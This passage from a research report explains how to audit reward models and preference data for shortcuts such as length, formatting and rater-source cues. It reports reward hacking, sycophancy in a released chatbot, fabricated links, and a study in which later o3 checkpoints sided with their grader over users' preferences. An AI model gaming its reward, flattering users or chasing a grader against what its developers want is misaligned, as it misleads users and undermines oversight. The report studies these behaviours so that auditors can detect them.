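Researchers noticed policies exploiting length before they paid much attention to formatting. Zhang and colleagues describe length as one of the best-documented forms of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. They cite Singhal and colleagues (2023) among the early studies of policies that write needlessly long responses.

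The first link still holds for length in much of the data. Zhang and colleagues counted words and found that chosen responses are about 20% longer than rejected ones in both Preference 700K and a set of Chatbot Arena votes, and 36% longer in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 made the choices. These averages don't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Developers now try to counteract this, so the old pattern may not appear in a new policy. Dong and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward when they labelled their policy's responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, notes that the usual ways of producing preference data often lead to overly long responses, and describes changing the models' data to encourage shorter ones. The choice of reward model can also greatly affect length. In the best-of-n test of RRM, the ordinary reward model selected responses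 about 70% longer than those RRM selected.

An auditor should now check whether the policy's answers are getting shorter as well as longer. Fein and colleagues found that four newer reward models were less accurate when the correct answer was long. A policy trained against one of them could learn to leave out useful explanation, and checking only for longer answers would miss this.

### Feedback that changed released chatbots

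In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a new stream of user feedback to the reward, which in this report's terms means it had added a rater group.

This case is relevant to feedback sources, but it isn't good evidence of a source shortcut. If users tend to approve of responses that agree with them, a reward model that accurately predicts their approval will reward agreement, whether or not it uses information about where the feedback came from. Users' approval is then a poor measure of what the developer wants, and a larger or better-balanced sample of the same feedback wouldn't fix that. Measuring how much the new feedback contributed would also require training the same update without it.

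A specific cue also spread through OpenAI's models, which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* summarises OpenAI's investigation. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal meant to identify good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

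The other third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, to which the habit had spread through what The Decoder describes as a feedback loop in training. So a policy can pick up a cue on prompts where the reward model favours it and carry it over to prompts where the reward model doesn't. An auditor who suspects that a bias applies only to one collection's prompts should therefore test the policy on other prompts too.

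Removing the reward may not be enough once the habit has spread. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing words for creatures. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The goblin case is good evidence that a small flaw in a reward can produce a visible habit. To be a source shortcut, the flaw would also have to come from a particular set of comparisons. A simple check would be to count creature words in the chosen and rejected responses from each source.

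### Other explanations for a growing cue

Suppose a policy uses more lists after training. A source shortcut is one possible cause, but there are at least three others.

**The raters like lists.** Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when two answers differed only in whether they used a list, people chose the list about as often as reward models did. If the intended users also prefer lists, the policy has learned something useful.

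However, a cue isn't always justified just because people like it. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci made a model include many more links in its answers, especially on sensitive topics, and that the links were almost always made up. A rater who doesn't click on a link may take it as a sign of a well-researched answer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version of a response with a link 87% of the time. The auditor should ask people whether they still prefer a response after checking it.

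**The reward model inherited the preference from its base model.** In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to those words.

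To rule out differences in preference data, they trained pairs of reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. In another experiment, 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and either the Llama or Gemma ones.

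The study looked at one-word answers and two kinds of value, and it didn't train policies on the reward models. Its results may not carry over to style, where work by Fein and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the preference data matter more than the base model. The auditor still has to keep the base model fixed when testing for a source shortcut.

**The policy has reached text unlike anything in the comparisons.** The reward model wasn't trained on such text, so it may rate some odd style highly by accident. We'd then expect the cue to appear late in training, even if it never predicted the winner in the data. Reward models trained with different random seeds would probably disagree about the policy's new responses. Collecting new comparisons between those responses and retraining the reward model should also correct the error.

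Zhang and colleagues' clean reward model shows why it is hard to choose between these explanations after the fact. They had removed every pair with bold text from its preference data, yet the model preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, and policies trained with it used more bold text than before. That rate is only just outside the range expected from guessing. If the preference is real, it could have come from the base model, or the reward model could have learned to favour something that resembles bold text, such as headings. Its scores for bold text could also be partly accidental, because its preference data contained no examples of it.

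The table shows what each explanation predicts if the auditor trains one policy against a reward model trained on data with the suspect artifact and another against a reward model trained on data without it.

| Explanation | How often the two policies use the cue | What blind human ratings show |
|---|---|---|
| Source shortcut | More often in the policy trained with the artifact | No preference for the extra use of the cue, or a preference against it |
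| Raters like the cue | More often in the policy trained with the artifact | A preference for the extra use of the cue |
| Inherited from the base model | About equally often, but the rate changes with a different base model | No difference due to the cue |
| Unfamiliar text | About equally often, or different in each run, and mostly late in training | No consistent difference |

More than one explanation can be right. For example, two policies might both use more lists because they share a base model, and the one trained with the artifact might use even more because of it.

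### The two-model check

The best way to test the whole chain is to run that comparison with a natural source cue. This is the most demanding test in an audit because it needs two reward models and two policies, so it makes sense to run it only after less demanding tests have found the first two links.

1. **Make two versions of the preference data.** Suppose one chatbot often ends with "I hope this helps!", and because it usually wins, the phrase appears in 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones. Remove the phrase everywhere. In the first version, put it back where it was. In the second, add it to 20% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, picked at random. Both versions now contain the phrase equally often, but it predicts the winner only in the first.
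2. **Train a reward model on each version.** Use the same base model, settings and order of pairs. Then check that the first model prefers the phrase more than the second does, and that they are equally accurate on pairs without it. If the first model doesn't prefer the phrase more, the second link is missing and there's no need to continue.
3. **Train a policy against each reward model.** Start from the same language model, use the same prompts, and save checkpoints along the way.
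4. **Compare checkpoints at equal distance from the starting policy.** Measure how often each uses the phrase on new prompts, and report the result separately for prompts that resemble each collection.
5. **Ask people to compare the responses.** They should resemble the intended users and shouldn't know which policy wrote which response.
6. **Repeat everything with several random seeds.** A difference between two single runs could be chance.

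The first step works well for a phrase, but an auditor can't remove a chatbot's whole style, because it stays recognisable after paraphrasing. The auditor can instead select different pairs for each version, so that the chatbot wins 70% of its comparisons in one and half in the other. This test is weaker because the versions will also differ in other ways, such as the proportion of labelling errors.

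The distance in the fourth step is the average, over a policy's own responses, of:

log(probability under the policy) − log(probability under the starting model)

The invented results below show why it matters.

| Reward model's data | Checkpoint | Distance | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase predicts the winner | Final | 20 | 40% |
| Phrase predicts the winner | Halfway | 10 | 21% |
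| Phrase doesn't predict the winner | Final | 10 | 20% |

The final checkpoints differ by 20 percentage points in how often they use the phrase, but by only one point at equal distance. The first policy used the phrase more often mainly because it had moved further. Detecting a real difference of five points, such as 20% against 25%, takes about 1,100 responses from each policy for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance threshold.

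Human ratings are necessary because the reward model with the suspected fault can't judge whether the policy exploited it. Having each reward model score both policies also helps. If the first reward model scores the policy trained with it clearly higher, but the second reward model's scores and the human ratings show no difference, the extra reward probably came from the cue.

It also helps to have people compare the responses again with the phrase deleted. If the first policy's responses lose, that policy has improved less in substance than the other, perhaps because learning the cue was an easier way to raise its score. If the two policies tie, the shortcut may have done users no harm beyond adding an unnecessary phrase. With 400 comparisons, a result within about five percentage points of 50% could be chance.

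Using best-of-n instead of policy training takes less compute. Both reward models score the same set of sampled responses, so any difference in which responses are selected comes from the reward models. Matching the distance from the starting policy is also easy, because for a given n it can't exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for the best of 64. But best-of-n can select only from what the starting policy already writes, so it will miss a cue that the policy would reach only after long training.

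### Experiments with natural sources

Several studies have tested parts of this chain with sources that nobody planted. Because they use DPO without a separate reward model, they test whether something in the data changes the policy but skip the second link.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied why OLMo 2, an open model, became more likely during DPO to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Twenty language models had generated the responses in the 378,000 training pairs. The researchers identified the four models most associated with the behaviour, removed their data and repeated the training. Harmful responses fell by 84% on 120 test prompts, and performance on grade-school maths did not drop.

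This is good evidence that the choice of generators can change a policy's behaviour. It's weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the policy also learned the behaviour directly from the data. In many of the pairs most associated with the behaviour, the request was harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected response refused. Swapping the labels on 30,000 suspect pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. An AI judge scored the results. The study didn't measure whether the policy had picked up the four generators' style.

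Blank and colleagues' sycophancy experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the generator, because the data contained hardly any examples of giving in to users. But their label swap also reversed every other difference between the two Qwen models that wrote the responses, including quality.

There is also some evidence that the rater group affects the policy. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined which brands language models recommend. GPT-4o had judged the preference data for Tülu 3, and DPO on that data moved the model's choices 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's favourite brands (90% interval 2 to 14). A search of a similar dataset for OLMo 3 found almost no brand recommendations, so the policy may have picked up the judge's taste indirectly. But the researchers had to measure GPT-4o's favourites with a later version than the one that labelled the data. Training a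 matching policy on another judge's labels would show whether the shift depends on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues compared policies trained on labels from an original reward model with policies trained on labels from a repaired one. This is closer to the two-model design, but they measured instruction following instead of the suspect cues.

An auditor could use the data to decide which cues to check in full. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted from the dataset alone how DPO would change the values an Olmo 3 model expresses. They compared the model's activations for chosen and rejected responses, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Goodfire reports that its predictions of behaviour explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. These methods work for DPO, where the policy learns directly from the pairs.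 With a separate reward model, the prediction would also have to account for which cues the reward model picks up.

### Policies that act on beliefs about their grader

In every case described so far, a policy could exploit the shortcut without representing the reward model. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this reward hacking without reward seeking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning, whether or not its developers intended the resulting behavior.

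Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study with OpenAI led by Højmark, trained models on made-up documents about their graders. For example, the documents might say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, but that the model's users or developers prefer ordinary loops. The model can't satisfy both. When the study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run, the later versions sided with the grader more often.

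In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same approach on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward seeking.

A reward-seeking policy could make source shortcuts harder to audit. If it had learned from documents that a certain rater group likes bullet points, it might use them on that group's prompts before any reward model rewarded them. In the two-model check, both policies would then use bullet points equally often, and the auditor could wrongly attribute this to a habit of their shared base model. To help distinguish reward-seeking from such a habit, the auditor could train a third policy from the same starting model, first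 giving it documents that say its grader dislikes bullet points.
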